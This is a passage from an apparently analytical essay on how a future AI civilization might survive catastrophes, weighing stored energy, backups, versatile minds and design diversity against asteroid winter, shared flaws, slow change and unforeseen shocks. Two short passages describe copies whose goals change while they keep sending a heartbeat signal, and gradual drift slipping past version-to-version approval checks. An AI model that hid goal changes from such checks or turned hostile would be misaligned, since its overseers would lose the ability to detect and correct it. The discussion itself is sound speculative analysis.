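| Flaw shared by all copies | Copies fail together | Help if something unaffected releases them | Little help if they share the flaw | Best protection |
| Slow change in conditions | Provide time | May become outdated | Best protection, if they can keep learning | Helps if better types can spread |
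| Something never imagined | Stocks may provide time | Help if one happens to fit and someone releases it | Help if they survive and understand it | Helps if one type happens to survive |

**Asteroid winter.** A large impact can throw up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilization could easily survive on nuclear power or several years of stored energy. It might also pause most of its minds and machines. If energy use fell in proportion, pausing nine-tenths of them would make a one-year supply last ten years. The paused minds would resemble dormant seeds, except that some minds or machines would have to keep running to restart them.

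Uniformity does little harm here, because the danger is visible and the same response works everywhere. Spare parts would matter as much as energy, since a civilization that could power its computers but not repair them would still decline. Stocks would not protect the civilization from an object large enough to melt the Earth's surface, but such impacts are far rarer, and better detection might allow the civilization to deflect the object.

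**A flaw shared by all copies.** Suppose an unusual message makes every copy of the main design stop working. Backups would fail too when they received it, and versatile minds might have no time to respond. Stored alternative designs might still work, but the copies that normally release them would have stopped working.

An automatic timer could release another design if the main one stopped sending a regular signal. This would work if the main design shut down completely. It would fail if the flaw changed the copies' goals while they kept sending the signal, and a broken transmitter could cause an unnecessary release.

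If 5 percent of the population already belonged to designs without the flaw, this minority would need no such timer. It could replace the lost capacity in a little over four doublings, as long as it could run the remaining machinery. But if the flawed copies had become hostile instead of stopping, they might outnumber the minority nineteen to one. Standing diversity would then protect the civilization only if the minority could defend itself or was physically separated enough from the hostile copies.

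**A slow change in conditions.** The supply of a useful metal might run down over thousands of years, or the sun might gradually grow brighter. The civilization would have time to study such a change, so a uniform population of versatile minds could adapt to it well. Stocks would delay the harm, but designs stored for the old conditions could become less useful as the change continued.

Resets could make this easy problem harder. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a fresh copy may need to learn a lot if the world has changed since the original was saved. Supervisors would also have to decide how to judge what it had learned. If they compared each new version with the last approved one and allowed a 1 percent change, a trait could grow to about 2.7 times its original value over a hundred tests without any version failing. If they compared each version with the original instead, they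 might block changes that the new conditions required.

A civilization with diverse designs can also adapt if the more successful ones can become more common. Diversity has the greatest advantage over versatile minds when nobody understands a change in the environment well enough to choose a response. A civilization that fixed both its designs and each design's share of the population would get little of this benefit.

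All four protections might fail against a danger that nobody had imagined. Stocks might still give versatile minds time to find an answer, if enough of those minds survived and could still do research. A civilization that had abandoned research to protect its goals would be much less likely to find one.

A group of different designs might include one that survived for reasons nobody had planned. If each design had an independent 10 percent chance of surviving an unknown shock, at least one of ten designs would survive 65 percent of the time. If half of all such shocks would destroy every possible design, that figure could not exceed 50 percent. Designs that shared hardware or training would also be more likely to fail together.

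Stored designs could be as varied as designs in use, and some might survive a shock because they were switched off, but someone or something would have to release the right one. Designs already in use would not have to wait for that decision, though at least one would have to be able to function in the environment after the shock.
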